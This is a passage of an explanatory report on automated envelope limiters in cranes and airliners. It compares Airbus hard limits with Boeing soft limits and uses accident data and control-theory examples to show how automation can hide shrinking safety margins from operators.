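# How automated limits on a system affect the human operator's understanding of its true margins

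## What an automated limit is and what counts as a margin

Many machines have automatic controls that keep them within the range of conditions in which they can work safely. For example, an airliner's computers limit commands that would stall the wing, and a crane stops its hoist when the load gets too heavy. Engineers call the safe range the envelope. A limiter is a function that changes or blocks commands to keep the machine inside the envelope. The operator is the person who controls or supervises the machine, such as a pilot, driver or control-room engineer.

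Limiters prevent accidents. Airbus (2023) reports 89 per cent fewer loss-of-control accidents for the latest generations of airliners, which have limiters, although the figure comes from a manufacturer and those aircraft differ from older ones in many other ways. But a limiter also keeps the operator from reaching the physical limit, the point at which the machine would stall, break, topple or collide. An operator who works with a limiter for years may never reach that point, and may have only a rough idea of how close it is on a given day. Researchers and accident investigators have therefore asked how well operators understand how much room they have left, and whether a limiter improves or worsens that understanding.

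### Limiters, alarms and autopilots

Crane standards distinguish an alarm, which informs the operator, from a limiter, which acts on the crane. BSI's *Cranes safety* (2024), the British edition of the European standard, covers devices that "restrict operation or provide operational information". The international standard, ISO's *Cranes* (2021), calls the informing device an indicator and the acting device a rated capacity limiter. An operator can ignore an indicator and keep lifting, but a limiter overrides the controls until the overload has gone and the operator has returned the lever to neutral. ISO does not allow the limiter to block a movement that would reduce the load. A crane often has both devices, and the indicator must then warn the operator as the load nears the rated capacity, when the limiter acts, and whenever someone has overridden the limiter.

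An autopilot differs from both because it does the task, holding height and heading while the pilot supervises. A limiter leaves the flying to the pilot and intervenes only near the limit. *Flying by Feeling* (Van Baelen, van Paassen and colleagues, 2021) describes the arrangement in Airbus aircraft as shared control, in which the flight computers mix the pilot's command with the automation's correction. The pilot can't control this mixing or feel it through the stick.

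Limits also differ in whether the operator can exceed them. The operator cannot exceed a hard limit, even intentionally, while the protection is working. For example, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes the protections of one new Airbus model as designed to stop the pilot exceeding limits "inadvertently or intentionally". The operator can exceed a soft limit with deliberate extra effort. *Design and Piloted Simulator Evaluation of Adaptive Safe Flight Envelope Protection Algorithm* (Lombaerts, Looye and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Boeing's design, in which a pilot who applies more than a set force to the controls can fly beyond the protected envelope.

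### Three margins, and a crane in the wind

A machine has at least three margins, and an operator can judge one correctly while being badly wrong about another.

A hypothetical crane is carrying 6 tonnes. Its limiter acts at 8 tonnes and its structure fails at 10. The distance to the limiter is the gap between the present state and the point where the limiter acts, here 8 − 6 = 2 tonnes. The built-in buffer is the gap between that point and the physical limit, here 10 − 8 = 2 tonnes. The two figures match only by coincidence. The operator changes the distance to the limiter with every lift, whereas the manufacturer chose the buffer at the design stage, and the operator may never have seen a figure for it.

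Now suppose that wind lowers the structure's failure load to 7.5 tonnes. The limiter still acts at 8 tonnes because nobody has changed it.

| | Calm air | Wind |
|---|---|---|
| Load on the hook | 6 t | 6 t |
| Limiter acts at | 8 t | 8 t |
| Structure fails at | 10 t | 7.5 t |
| Distance to the limiter | 2 t | 2 t |
| Built-in buffer | 2 t | −0.5 t |
| Distance to failure | 4 t | 1.5 t |

The operator's display reads 6 tonnes out of a permitted 8 in both columns. In the wind, though, the buffer is negative, so the crane fails before the cut-out activates. An operator who adds another 1.5 tonnes, relying on the limiter to stop the lift if the load is too great, breaks the crane while the display still shows half a tonne remaining.

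Remaining control authority is how much corrective action the controls or actuators can still supply. The load on the hook does not measure it. Suppose the wind also pushes the boom sideways, and the motor that turns the boom needs 70 per cent of its torque to hold the boom still. The other 30 per cent is the remaining control authority. If a gust requires more than that, the motor saturates, meaning it reaches its maximum torque and can correct no further. The boom then swings, even though the load is still far below the 8 tonnes at which the limiter would act.

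Wind causes a similar problem for operators of real cranes as in the invented case, although it does so by adding a load that the sensors miss rather than by weakening the structure. FEM's *Safety Issues in Wind Turbine Installation and Transportation* (2017), a guideline from the European crane makers' federation, describes how the effect depends on the wind's direction. Wind from the side loads the boom in a way that the limiter does not detect, and the display looks much as it would in still air. Wind from the front takes some of the boom's weight, so the display reads low and the crane is already overloaded when the limiter cuts out. Wind from behind has the opposite effect, and the limiter cuts out early. An operator who turns a load through half a circle can meet all three effects in a single lift, even if the wind stays the same.

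The size of the error depends on an assumption about the load. European design rules assume that a load presents 1 square metre to the wind per tonne, with a drag factor of 1.2. Turbine rotor blades often present five to ten times that area. For such loads FEM gives a lower permitted wind speed:

v = v_chart × √(1.2 m / (A c))

where v_chart is the wind speed on the crane's capacity chart, m the mass in tonnes, A the area in square metres and c the drag factor. A load of 50 tonnes with an area of 77 square metres and a drag factor of 1.3 brings a chart limit of 9 metres per second down to about 7. The square root is there because wind pressure rises with the square of wind speed. Construction Plant-hire Association's *The Effect of Wind on Mobile Cranes In-service*, a British trade note, makes the same point and advises operators to watch the wind gauge constantly. That gives them a second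 instrument for a quantity that the load display does not capture.

### Angle of attack, stall and load factor

Most of the evidence on limiters comes from aviation, so this report uses some aviation terms. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It differs from the angle of the nose above the horizon, so an aircraft that is sinking fast with its nose level has a large angle of attack. Lift increases with the angle of attack up to a critical value. Beyond that value the wing stalls, which means that the air separates from its upper surface, lift falls and drag rises. The FAA's *Angle of Attack Awareness*, a fact sheet for private pilots, stresses that a wing can stall at any airspeed, because the cause is too large an angle and not too low a speed. It adds that the angle is essentially "invisible" to the pilot without a dedicated indicator.

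Load factor is the lift on the wings divided by the aircraft's weight, in units of g. In straight and level flight it is 1. In a level turn the wings tilt and only part of their lift acts upwards, so they must produce more lift to support the aircraft's weight. The load factor at a bank angle φ is 1/cos φ, which is 2 at 60 degrees. Since lift at a given angle of attack grows with the square of speed, the stalling speed rises with the square root of the load factor. In a 60-degree turn it is therefore higher by a factor of √2, or about 40 per cent, the figure given by the GAJSC, a US steering committee on private-flying safety. A pilot who holds the same airspeed in the turn loses much of the margin above the stall.

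Load factor also matters for structural strength. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Factor of safety* requires a safety factor of 1.5 on the greatest load that engineers expect the structure to meet in service. If that load corresponds to 2.5 g, the structure should survive roughly 3.75 g, and the difference is a built-in buffer. Regulators also stop manufacturers from making the limiter too strict. For an Embraer business jet, the FAA (2014) required that the load-factor limiter still allow at least 2.5 g with flaps and slats retracted, because a pilot may have to pull hard to avoid something.

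The stall angle is not entirely fixed. The FAA's fact sheet treats it as constant for a given wing and flap setting, which is accurate enough for light aircraft, but Airbus' *Stall Tests* (2023) adds a dependence on Mach number, the aircraft's speed relative to that of sound. The physical limit is also partly a matter of definition, because Airbus takes the onset of buffeting as the stall when the buffeting is severe enough to deter the crew from going further. Airbus' *Tuning Angle of Attack Protections at High Mach Number* (2023) states that, at high altitude, the limiting angle defined this way falls as Mach number rises.

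### The protections of an A320-type aircraft

The Airbus A320 is a fly-by-wire aircraft. The pilot moves a sidestick, computers process the movement, and electrical signals drive the control surfaces. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, described the system in its 2010 report on the A320 that ditched in the Hudson River. The relation between the stick's movement and the aircraft's response is called a control law. In normal law, the everyday mode, the aircraft cannot stall.

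The angle-of-attack protection has two thresholds, whereas the crane had one. Below the first, alpha-prot, the stick works normally, and pulling it back commands a load factor. Above alpha-prot, the computers switch modes, and the stick's position commands an angle of attack. Pulling the stick fully back takes the aircraft to the second threshold, alpha-max, but no further. The stall occurs at an angle of attack above alpha-max. If the pilot lets go of the stick, the aircraft returns to alpha-prot and stays there. A separate function, alpha floor, automatically adds thrust when the angle of attack passes a set value.

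The distance to the limiter is the margin up to alpha-prot, and the built-in buffer is the margin from alpha-prot to the stall. The pilot can use that buffer only as far as alpha-max. Airbus' *Tuning of Low Speed Protections* (2023) explains that the company's engineers choose the thresholds after finding the stall angle in flight tests. On the airspeed scale, a black and amber strip begins at the speed for alpha-prot and a red strip begins at the speed for alpha-max. These strips show how far away the limiter is, but not how far the stall lies beyond the start of the red strip.

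Other protections in normal law have fixed limits, which Lombaerts and colleagues list. With flaps, slats and landing gear retracted, the load factor stays between −1 and 2.5 g. The nose stays between 15 degrees below the horizon and 30 above, and the bank angle cannot exceed 67 degrees, which is about the steepest bank at which the aircraft can hold a level turn at 2.5 g.

All this holds in normal law, which survives any single failure but not every combination of failures. Some combinations cause a reversion, an automatic change to a mode with fewer protections. According to Lombaerts and colleagues, alternate law removes the angle-of-attack and bank protections but keeps the load-factor limit. Van Baelen and colleagues worked with a version that loses only the angle-of-attack protection, and Airbus says that some or all protections may be unavailable, depending on the failure. Direct law,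 a further step down, has none. A full pull on the stick that safely produces alpha-max in normal law can stall the aircraft in alternate law.

For the A321neo XLR, a long-range relative of the A320, the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2024) do not require a stall warning in normal operation, because the stall protection then keeps the aircraft from stalling. They do require a warning after any failure of that protection, unless the manufacturer can show the failure to be extremely improbable.

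### What it means to understand a margin

An operator who understands a margin knows its present size, what sets it and what would change it. The crane operator in the wind knew the exact size of one margin, the distance to the limiter, but not that the cut-out point rested on an assumption about wind, and so had no reason to suspect that the buffer had gone.

Pilots can have the same gap in their understanding. A pilot can see at a glance how far the present speed is from the amber strip. Knowing what sets that distance requires knowing that the strip represents an angle of attack, converted into a speed for the present weight and flap setting. The pilot also has to consider what would change the distance, such as Mach number, a steep turn, a reversion, or ice. Ice is the closest parallel to the crane. Lombaerts and colleagues point out that the protection thresholds are based on a healthy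 aircraft, so ice on the wings can lower the true stall angle well below alpha-max. The FAA's 2024 conditions require Airbus to verify that the protection still works when ice lowers the stall angle, but only for the ice build-up that the certification rules define.

People disagree about how much of this an operator needs, starting with whether the computer or the operator should have final authority at the limit. Airbus gives it to the computers so that a pilot in an emergency can pull the stick fully back without fear of stalling, while Boeing leaves it with the pilot in case the designers did not foresee the emergency.

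People also disagree about what the operator must be told. Airbus advises crews to use full back stick when the situation demands it, but to treat any stall warning as real because the aircraft may have reverted to an unprotected law. This advice includes no figure for the buffer. After the Hudson accident, the NTSB recommended that Airbus pilots also be trained on features of the angle-of-attack protection that can alter the aircraft's pitch response even in normal law. Under certain conditions, these features weaken the pilot's stick input and keep the aircraft short of alpha-max. The FAA has raised similar concerns about the A321neo XLR. Its *Special Conditions* (2022) covers crews' awareness of the control surfaces and of the active mode, which bears on remaining control authority. In another proceeding, the FAA worried that crews might not notice that the aircraft was low on energy.

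Giving operators more information may not help. A pilot may not take in another display or warning in the seconds when it matters, and a driver who can see exactly how much margin is left may decide to drive closer to the limit.

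## Whether a limit should be absolute or open to override

At the limit, Airbus gives final authority to the computers and Boeing gives it to the pilot. Both companies hold the pilot responsible for the flight, and both want a pilot in an emergency to get as much from the aircraft as it can safely deliver. They disagree about how well a pilot can judge a margin in a few alarming seconds, and therefore about how much the pilot needs to know about it.

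### The case for a hard limit

Suppose an airliner is descending through cloud towards a hillside. The ground proximity warning sounds between 5 and 60 seconds before impact, depending on the equipment. The pilot then has to climb as steeply as the aircraft can manage, pulling up hard enough to clear the hill without stalling the wing or overloading the structure.

*Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (Rogers, 1999) describes how crews fly close to the stall in an aircraft with conventional controls. They apply full thrust and raise the nose at 3 degrees per second to between 15 and 20 degrees. They hold it there until they trigger the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column near the stall, and then fly at the edge of the shaking. That edge is hard to hold because changes in speed and thrust keep altering the force on the column. After an American Airlines crew flew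 into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, investigators concluded that the aircraft could have been climbing 300 feet above the point of impact if it had been held perfectly at the shaker angle.

When an Airbus pilot pulls the stick fully back and selects full thrust, the speed brakes, which are wing panels that reduce lift, retract automatically. The computers then hold either the best angle of attack or the highest permitted load factor, depending on the speed. The pilot does not have to find the limit, because the stick's rear stop corresponds to it.

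John Lauber, then head of Airbus' safety office in Washington, made the company's case for absolute limits to Aviation Today (1999). An airline pilot can spend a whole career rarely exceeding 1.25 g, and few experience anything near 2.5 g in training. Such a pilot does not know what 2.5 g feels like and may well pull too cautiously and lose height. Lauber compared the limiter to anti-skid brakes, which take over the braking from the pilot and stop the aircraft better. Lauber added that the limits give every model the same feel, from the 120-seat A319 to the 350-seat A340, and that this consistency builds skill and confidence.

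One of the ten cockpit requirements in Airbus (2017) is that crews can exercise their full authority through "intuitive actions", with a design that aims to remove the risk of overstressing or overcontrolling the aircraft. Pulling the stick all the way back is a highly intuitive action, and the captain of US Airways flight 1549 did it just before touching down on the Hudson.

On this view the pilot needs to know that the protection exists and that it is working at the moment. Only the engineers need to know how many degrees lie between alpha-max and the stall. The pilot has little to remember but must trust the protection, and in the 1990s Airbus had not won that trust everywhere. Rogers found that no US airline flying these aircraft used the full-back-stick procedure, because none thought it prudent. Their crews instead used a technique meant for aircraft without the protection.

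### The case for an override

In the 1990s, the NASA researcher Charles Billings set out the best-known theoretical case for the opposing view, which he called human-centred automation. He argued that because pilots are responsible for the safety of the flight, they must be in command. To command, they must be involved in what the aircraft is doing, and to be involved, they must be informed. Because any automatic system can fail, pilots must also be able to monitor it, so its behaviour has to be predictable. The pilot and the automation must also each be able to tell what the other is trying to do. The FAA's *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996) opens with an accident in which this last condition was not met. The crew and the autopilot of an A300 worked against each other at Nagoya, Japan, and 264 people died.

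Billings asked whether a pilot has full authority to do "whatever is necessary to avoid an imminent collision" if software limits the controls. Rogers, an A320 captain, took up the question for the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest pilots' union in North America. Rogers argues that a limiter prevents some pilot errors but makes designers' errors impossible to correct in flight, and gives several examples of designers' errors.

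- An A320 landed on a wet runway at Warsaw in 1993. To prevent a crew from using reverse thrust in the air, the software withheld it until both main wheels carried enough weight. The aircraft was skimming over the water with too little weight on its wheels, so the braking devices stayed locked out until it was too late to stop on the runway. Airbus later changed the logic.
- The F-16 fighter has hard limits. Its designers had not predicted a deep stall, a condition in which the aircraft settles at a very large angle of attack, and the flight computer withheld the control movement that a pilot needed to get out. The pilot could only eject. The F-16 later received a manual override.
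- Airbus designed a monitor on the A300 that reset a cockpit system if the roll rate changed too fast, on the assumption that no A300 would ever exceed the trigger value. One did, during an upset, and the crew temporarily lost all their displays.

Only the F-16's limiter is strictly an envelope protection. The other two cases involve different automatic functions, but they also show that designers can be wrong about what an aircraft will encounter. Lauber conceded to Aviation Today that Airbus' designers had probably not foreseen every circumstance. Rogers pointed out that the Airbus software contains a special control law for an aircraft that has already left the normal envelope, which would be unnecessary if that could never happen.

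*Top-Level Automation* (Rosenkrans, 2012) reports a talk by Mike Carriker, Boeing's chief pilot for new aircraft. Carriker wanted pilots to have the same capability as the automatic system and to practise using it by hand, so that when the automation drops out they recognise the situation and know how the aircraft flies. Pilots trained this way need a working knowledge of the margins, while Lauber's approach requires only that they trust the limiter.

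The union's preferred design keeps the hard limits for ordinary use and adds an override. In the version that Aviation Today describes, one press of a button on the sidestick would raise the load-factor limit from 2.5 to 3 g, and a second press would raise it to 3.5 g. Other manufacturers already offered something similar. On one Embraer jet, a single button on the control yoke disables the stick pusher, a device that forces the nose down before a stall. Lauber objected that an extra half g could stall an aircraft that was already close to stalling. Airlines would also have to train pilots to use the button, and there was no data to base that training on.

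### How the Boeing 777 signals its limits

Most aircraft have speed stability. The pilot trims the aircraft by adjusting the tail so that the aircraft holds a chosen speed with no force on the column. Flying slower than that requires a pull, which grows as the speed falls. Airbus gave up this property in its fly-by-wire aircraft, which hold their flight path when the pilot lets go of the stick, even if the speed is changing. This is one reason they needed automatic protection at low speed. Boeing kept speed stability in the 777, its first fly-by-wire airliner, and built the aircraft's soft limits around it.

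A pilot can normally trim away the force needed to keep pulling or pushing on the controls. Near the stall, the 777's computers stop accepting nose-up trim, so the pilot can go slower only by continuing to pull. At excessive speed they stop accepting nose-down trim, and the pilot has to keep pushing to go faster. Bank-angle protection works through the control wheel. Past about 35 degrees of bank, the wheel pushes back towards level, and if the pilot lets go, the aircraft rolls back to within 30 degrees. The pilot can keep a steeper bank by holding the wheel against the force.

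The two aircraft differ less than the labels "hard" and "soft" suggest. As Lombaerts and colleagues describe it, the A320 holds any bank up to 33 degrees with the stick centred. Beyond that, the stick's position commands a bank angle, so the pilot has to keep the stick over to sustain the turn. Both aircraft therefore discourage steep banks from about the same point. They differ at 67 degrees, where the A320 prevents any steeper bank whatever the pilot does.

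The force on the 777's controls gives the pilot some indication of the margin. It rises as the aircraft moves away from its trimmed speed, so a pilot looking out at a hillside can feel that the aircraft is slow and getting slower without checking an instrument. An Airbus sidestick has a simple spring whose force depends only on how far the pilot moves the stick, so a given deflection feels the same in cruise as at alpha-max.

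According to Rogers, however, a 777 pilot gets no indication of reaching 2.5 g other than the growing force, and airliners do not usually carry a g meter. The force shows that the load is increasing but does not mark the design limit or show how much strength remains beyond it. Rogers proposed adding a warning through the controls or by sound. The 777 signals a stall more clearly, with a stick shaker, other warnings and a marker on the attitude display that shows how far the nose can rise.

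Airbus may have had little choice but to make its limits absolute. Rogers cites unpublished research by Boeing and Calspan, a flight-research company, which suggested that rising forces work poorly on a controller that moves only a short distance, as a sidestick does. Researchers have since tried adding forces to sidesticks in simulators, with better results.

### Which design gives the better escape

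ALPA tested the hard-limit argument by having its pilots fly simulated terrain escapes in two real aircraft, an Airbus A330-200 at Toulouse and a Boeing 777-300 at Seattle. The pilots compared the conventional pull of 3 degrees per second with the full-back-stick procedure in the Airbus and with a more aggressive pull to 17.5 degrees of pitch in the Boeing.

In the A330, the full pull gave better and more consistent escapes than the conventional one, with no greater risk of leaving the envelope and no need for special training. The aggressive pull was generally better in the 777 too. Rogers's team found that neither aircraft had a distinct advantage in open-loop performance, meaning its response to a set control input. When pilots had to steer to a target, they reached it sooner and more consistently in the A330. The 777 could pitch up faster and reach a higher load factor, which shortened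 the time it spent below its starting height but did not necessarily reduce the height it lost.

These results support Airbus on speed and consistency. They are more persuasive because they come from a union committee that wanted pilots to have more authority. The evaluation pilots still preferred the 777's soft limits, but Rogers calls this a subjective judgement, based on the premise that designers may not foresee every situation. The escapes the pilots flew did not test that premise.

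The trial has weaknesses as a comparison of limits. The A330 and the 777 are different aircraft, so some of the difference in handling may not come from the protections. The pilots also knew that an escape was coming. A surprised airline crew might hesitate more, which would favour the procedure that requires less judgement. Or they might pull without thinking, which would make the hard limit matter even more.

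In *Design and evaluation of a Flight Envelope Protection haptic feedback system*, Ellerbroek, Rodriguez Martin and colleagues (2016) had seven A330 pilots fly a simulated A320 through windshear, a sudden change of wind that can reduce an aircraft's airspeed close to the ground. The pilots flew the same simulated aircraft in normal law, with stall protection, and in alternate law, without it. The experimenters measured how far the angle of attack went beyond alpha-prot. In their model, the stick shaker began 1.5 degrees above alpha-prot and alpha-max was 2 degrees above it, so the pilots had a narrow band to aim for.

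The average excess differed significantly between the two laws (p < 0.01), and pilots moved the stick more moderately in normal law, where its position commands an angle of attack directly. The experiment mainly tested added stick forces, which helped most in alternate law. This suggests that pilots found the right angle harder to hold without the limiter. In a second scenario, an approach with ice forming on the wings, the differences in angle-of-attack margin followed no clear pattern. The study had only seven pilots and compared a hard limit with no limit. A soft limit like the 777's, which has its own force cues, might have done better than alternate law. A more decisive test would give ordinary crews the same aircraft with hard limits in some runs and soft limits in others, and would present them with events they did not expect.

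### Accident rates by aircraft generation

Accident records cover far more flights than any experiment. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts Western-built jets into four generations. Generation 3 dates from 1980 and has electronic displays and flight management computers. Generation 4 dates from 1988 and adds fly-by-wire controls with envelope protection. Generation 4 jets made 59 per cent of the 35.2 million flights in 2025.

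| Ten-year average to 2025, per million flights | Generation 3 | Generation 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Fatal accidents, leaving out those that killed only people on the ground | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Aircraft destroyed or beyond economic repair | 0.44 | 0.10 |

The gap is larger for loss of control in flight, the kind of accident that envelope protection should prevent. From 1958 to 2025, the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents was 91 per cent lower for generation 4 aircraft than for generation 3. Airbus' *Accident Rates by Category & Generation* also reports that generation 4 has had no such accident in the past decade. Generation 4 aircraft had made more than 293 million flights by the end of 2025.

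The published rates are evidence about whether some form of envelope protection helps, but not about whether hard or soft limits are better, because generation 4 combines Airbus aircraft with the Boeing 777 and 787. Airbus aircraft made 79 per cent of the generation's flights in 2025, but the rates are not broken down by design.

Even on that narrower question, other improvements account for part of the gap. Generation 4 also has a 60 per cent lower rate of fatal runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the side or end of the runway. It has had no accidents in the past decade in which a crew flew a controllable aircraft into the ground. Hard limits may help a crew escape from terrain, but better navigation and terrain warnings prevent many such accidents before the crew needs to escape.

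The fall in runway excursions allows a rough correction for improvements other than envelope protection. If those improvements explain the whole 60 per cent fall and cut the loss-of-control rate by the same proportion, that rate would have dropped to 40 per cent of its generation 3 level. The actual rate is 9 per cent of that level, so envelope protection would have to account for a further cut of more than three-quarters. The assumption is crude, since Airbus credits part of the fall in runway excursions to energy-management systems that arrived with generation 4. But the calculation suggests that the effect of envelope protection could still be large after a substantial correction.

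The comparison is also skewed because the 91 per cent figure averages over each generation's whole life, and generation 3 started eight years earlier, when flying was more dangerous for every type. Airbus attributes a notable part of the long decline in accidents to regulation, safety culture and better training. A pilot flying an A320 today was trained differently from one who flew an MD-80 in 1985, so the limiter is only one of the differences between the two cases.

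Accident rates also differ between airlines. InTravelReport (2026) gives 2025 figures from IATA, the airlines' trade association. Carriers on IATA's safety-audit registry had 0.98 accidents per million flights, and those outside it had 2.55. IATA's own members had 0.72 and non-members 3.09. These rates cover all accidents, so they are not directly comparable with the fatal rates above. Still, the gap between groups of airlines is about as large as the gap between generations 3 and 4. If the safer airlines also tend to buy newer aircraft, some of what looks like the effect of the aircraft is due to the airline, and vice versa.

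Recent years provide little evidence because accidents have become so rare. According to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*, there were no loss-of-control accidents on any type of aircraft that year. With so few accidents, the rates also depend heavily on which ones are counted. Airbus left out the Boeing 787 that crashed in June 2025 after losing engine thrust, killing 241 people on board, because investigators had not yet established the cause. A better comparison would match the A320 with the later Boeing 737s, which Airbus places in generation 3, by airline and year.

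### How often an override would save an aircraft, and how often destroy one

A higher load-factor limit helps only if the wing can produce the extra lift. Stalling speed rises with load factor, so the highest load factor a wing can reach before stalling is (V/Vs)², where V is the speed and Vs the stalling speed in level flight. The wing can reach 2.5 g only above about 1.6 times Vs. On approach, at perhaps 1.3 times Vs, it stalls at about 1.7 g, so a pilot gains nothing there by pressing Rogers's button. Removing the angle-of-attack limit as well would add only the small amount of lift between alpha-max and the stall, with the danger that Lauber described.

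At high speed the button could matter. For an aircraft pulling out of a dive at constant speed and constant load factor n, the height lost is

Δh = (V²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ) / (n − 1)]

where γ is the dive angle at the start and g the acceleration due to gravity. The table gives the result for a hypothetical 30-degree dive at 390 knots, or 200 metres per second.

| Load factor in the pull-out | Height lost |
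|---|---|
| 2.5 g, the hard limit | 1,145 feet |
| 3 g, one press | 870 feet |
| 3.5 g, two presses | 700 feet |

One press saves about 275 feet and two save about 445. Aviation Today reports that 100 feet separates survival from death in most accidents in which a crew flies into terrain, so these amounts are useful. But they apply only to an aircraft diving fast towards ground that it would narrowly hit at 2.5 g and narrowly miss at 3 or 3.5 g.

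Advocates of an override usually cite a 1985 incident in which a China Airlines Boeing 747SP lost power on one engine over the Pacific, rolled over and fell from about 40,000 feet to 9,000 in two minutes. The crew exceeded 5 g while recovering the aircraft. The loads tore off large parts of the tail, but it landed safely at San Francisco. Ellerbroek and colleagues state that a hard limit would have made this recovery impossible.

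That is probably too strong. By the formula, recovering from even a vertical dive at 545 knots takes about 7,500 feet more at a steady 2.5 g than at a steady 5 g. The crew recovered with 9,000 feet to spare and did not hold 5 g throughout. The calculation leaves out changes in speed and the aircraft's tumbling, so it cannot show that a limited aircraft would have survived, but it makes survival plausible. Lauber answered instead that an Airbus A340 in the same situation would have stopped holding its altitude as the speed fell and descended to keep its speed, so the upset would not have developed. Nobody can test that answer against the actual event, and it does not cover upsets with other causes, such as severe wake turbulence from another aircraft.

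In a second, simulated case that Rogers describes, a pilot recovered a Boeing 727 from a severe upset by pulling a peak of 3.5 to 4 g. The aircraft lost more than 5,000 feet and finished less than 5,000 feet above the ground. With a 2.5 g limit, it would have lost considerably more height.

Accidents in which pilots exceeded an aircraft's limits support the case for making limits absolute. In 2001 the first officer of American Airlines flight 587, an A300 without fly-by-wire controls, pushed the rudder pedals hard from side to side after the aircraft met another's wake. The tail fin broke off, and 265 people died. In 2009 the captain of Colgan Air flight 3407 responded to the stick shaker by pulling back, and kept pulling as the stick pusher acted to lower the nose. The pusher was in effect a soft limit, which he could feel through the column and overrode. The aircraft stalled and crashed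 near Buffalo, killing 50.

An override would also let the pilot fly at loads the manufacturer has not fully analyzed. Rogers tried to estimate how many g an A320 could withstand late in a flight, after burning much of its fuel. At a take-off weight of 169,750 pounds, 2.5 g with the required safety factor of 1.5 corresponds to a total load of about 636,600 pounds. Dividing by a descent weight of 130,000 pounds gives 4.9 g. But Airbus' head of engineering told Rogers that no analysis supported that figure, and that the only assured strength was about 3.8 g at any fuel load. A pilot deciding whether to pull 4 g would therefore not know whether the aircraft could withstand it.

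Airbus and the pilots' union disagree about how often two things would happen. The first is an emergency in which exceeding the limit would prevent a crash without breaking the aircraft. Lauber thinks such emergencies are so rare, once the limiter has prevented most upsets, that designers should concentrate on the common causes of fatal crashes. Rogers thinks nobody can estimate how often unforeseen emergencies will occur, and would let the pilot choose between certain impact and possible structural failure. The second is a frightened or mistaken pilot overriding the limiter and stalling or breaking an aircraft that it would have saved. Lauber expects this to happen with pilots who have never flown near 2.5 g, while Rogers expects that requiring a deliberate extra action, such as pressing a button, would prevent most accidental use.

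## The view that the fault lies in missing feedback

Lauber and Rogers disagreed about who should have final authority at the limit. In the 1980s some psychologists argued that the trouble often starts earlier, while the automation can still compensate for a fault. Because the machine keeps running normally, the operator does not see the signs that would have revealed the fault. These psychologists thought it mattered less whether a limit was hard or soft than whether the operator could tell how much correction the automation was applying and how much more it could apply.

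### Bainbridge on camouflage

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is mainly about process plants, where automatic controllers hold quantities such as temperature and flow at their targets. A sudden breakdown is fairly easy to notice, but a gradual one is harder because the controller can "camouflage" it by correcting for each change. If a cooler slowly clogs, for instance, the controller opens the coolant valve a little further each hour and the temperature stays on target. The temperature starts to rise only when the valve is fully open, and by then the operators may be unable to stop it.

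Telling operators to watch more closely does not help much. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happened. Some plants made operators keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators who controlled a plant by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must suddenly take over from an automatic controller does not have that time, and may also be out of practice.

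Bainbridge proposed that the automatic system should itself monitor the plant's variables for unusual movements, and that it should "fail obviously". The second proposal conflicts with graceful degradation, a quality engineers often admire, in which performance declines gradually instead of collapsing. Bainbridge thought machines should not imitate this human trait, because a gradual decline is hard to notice.

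A controller gives the operator more time when it compensates for a fault for as long as it can, and in an aircraft that time may be valuable. But the operator can use the time only if they know the fault exists. The controller can provide both time and warning if it keeps correcting and also reports how much correction it is applying.

### How a steady reading can hide a shrinking reserve

A small model shows how the camouflage works. Let y be the quantity on the operator's display, with a target of zero. A disturbance d pushes it up and an automatic correction u pushes it down, so that

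dy/dt = d − u

The disturbance starts at zero and grows by 0.5 units per minute each minute, so d = 0.5t after t minutes. The correction has two parts, one proportional to the present error and one to the error accumulated so far:

u = K_p y + K_i ∫ y dt, up to a maximum of 10

Engineers call this proportional-plus-integral control, and it is very common. Let the integral gain K_i be 5.

After a short settling period, y becomes constant, which requires the correction to grow as fast as the disturbance. The proportional part is then constant too, so all the growth comes from the integral part, which grows at a rate of 5y. Setting 5y = 0.5 gives y = 0.1. The proportional gain K_p affects how quickly y settles but not the value it settles at.

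At minute 20 the correction reaches its maximum of 10. The disturbance keeps growing, and from then on y = 0.1 + 0.25(t − 20)².

| Minute | Disturbance d | Correction u | Displayed quantity y | Control authority left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 75% |
| 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0.1 | 25% |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 | none |
| 22 | 11 | 10 | 1.1 | none |
| 24 | 12 | 10 | 4.1 | none |

The operator sees the same reading, 0.1, at minute 5 and minute 15, although the controller has used a quarter of its authority in one case and three-quarters in the other. The reading depends only on how fast the disturbance is growing, so it doesn't show how much authority remains. If the disturbance stopped growing at minute 15, y would fall to zero and the display would show no error, but the controller would still need three-quarters of its authority to hold y at zero. Better tuning makes the reading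 even less informative, since y would settle at 0.01 with an integral gain of 50.

An operator who takes over at minute 24 cannot bring y back even with full manual correction, because the disturbance is 12 and the actuator can supply only 10. The operator has to find another actuator or remove the cause while y rises by 2 units a minute. An operator who had seen u at minute 15 would have had five minutes to look for the cause while the system was still stable.

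### Norman's autopilot and first officer

By the late 1980s, critics of "overautomation" argued that machines had taken people out of the control loop, meaning the cycle of acting, seeing the result and correcting. In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989, published by the Royal Society in 1990), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman accepted much of this description but disagreed about the cause. Norman thought automation was at an awkward intermediate level. It could do routine work, but it could not handle every abnormal event or keep people informed as a human colleague would. He concluded that designers should make it either less capable or more capable.

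One of Norman's cases is a captain's 1987 report to NASA's voluntary incident-reporting system. A three-engined airliner had just levelled off at 35,000 feet. The second officer, who managed the fuel, was feeding all three engines from tank 2 but noticed that the level in tank 3 was falling. The captain sent him to the cabin to look at the wing, then saw that the control wheel was turned to the right and asked the first officer to disconnect the autopilot. When the autopilot was disconnected, the aircraft began to roll. Fuel was pouring from one wing, and the aircraft was already about 2,000 pounds out of balance. The autopilot had been turning the wheel little by little to hold the wings level, and none of the three crew members had noticed until they investigated the odd fuel reading.

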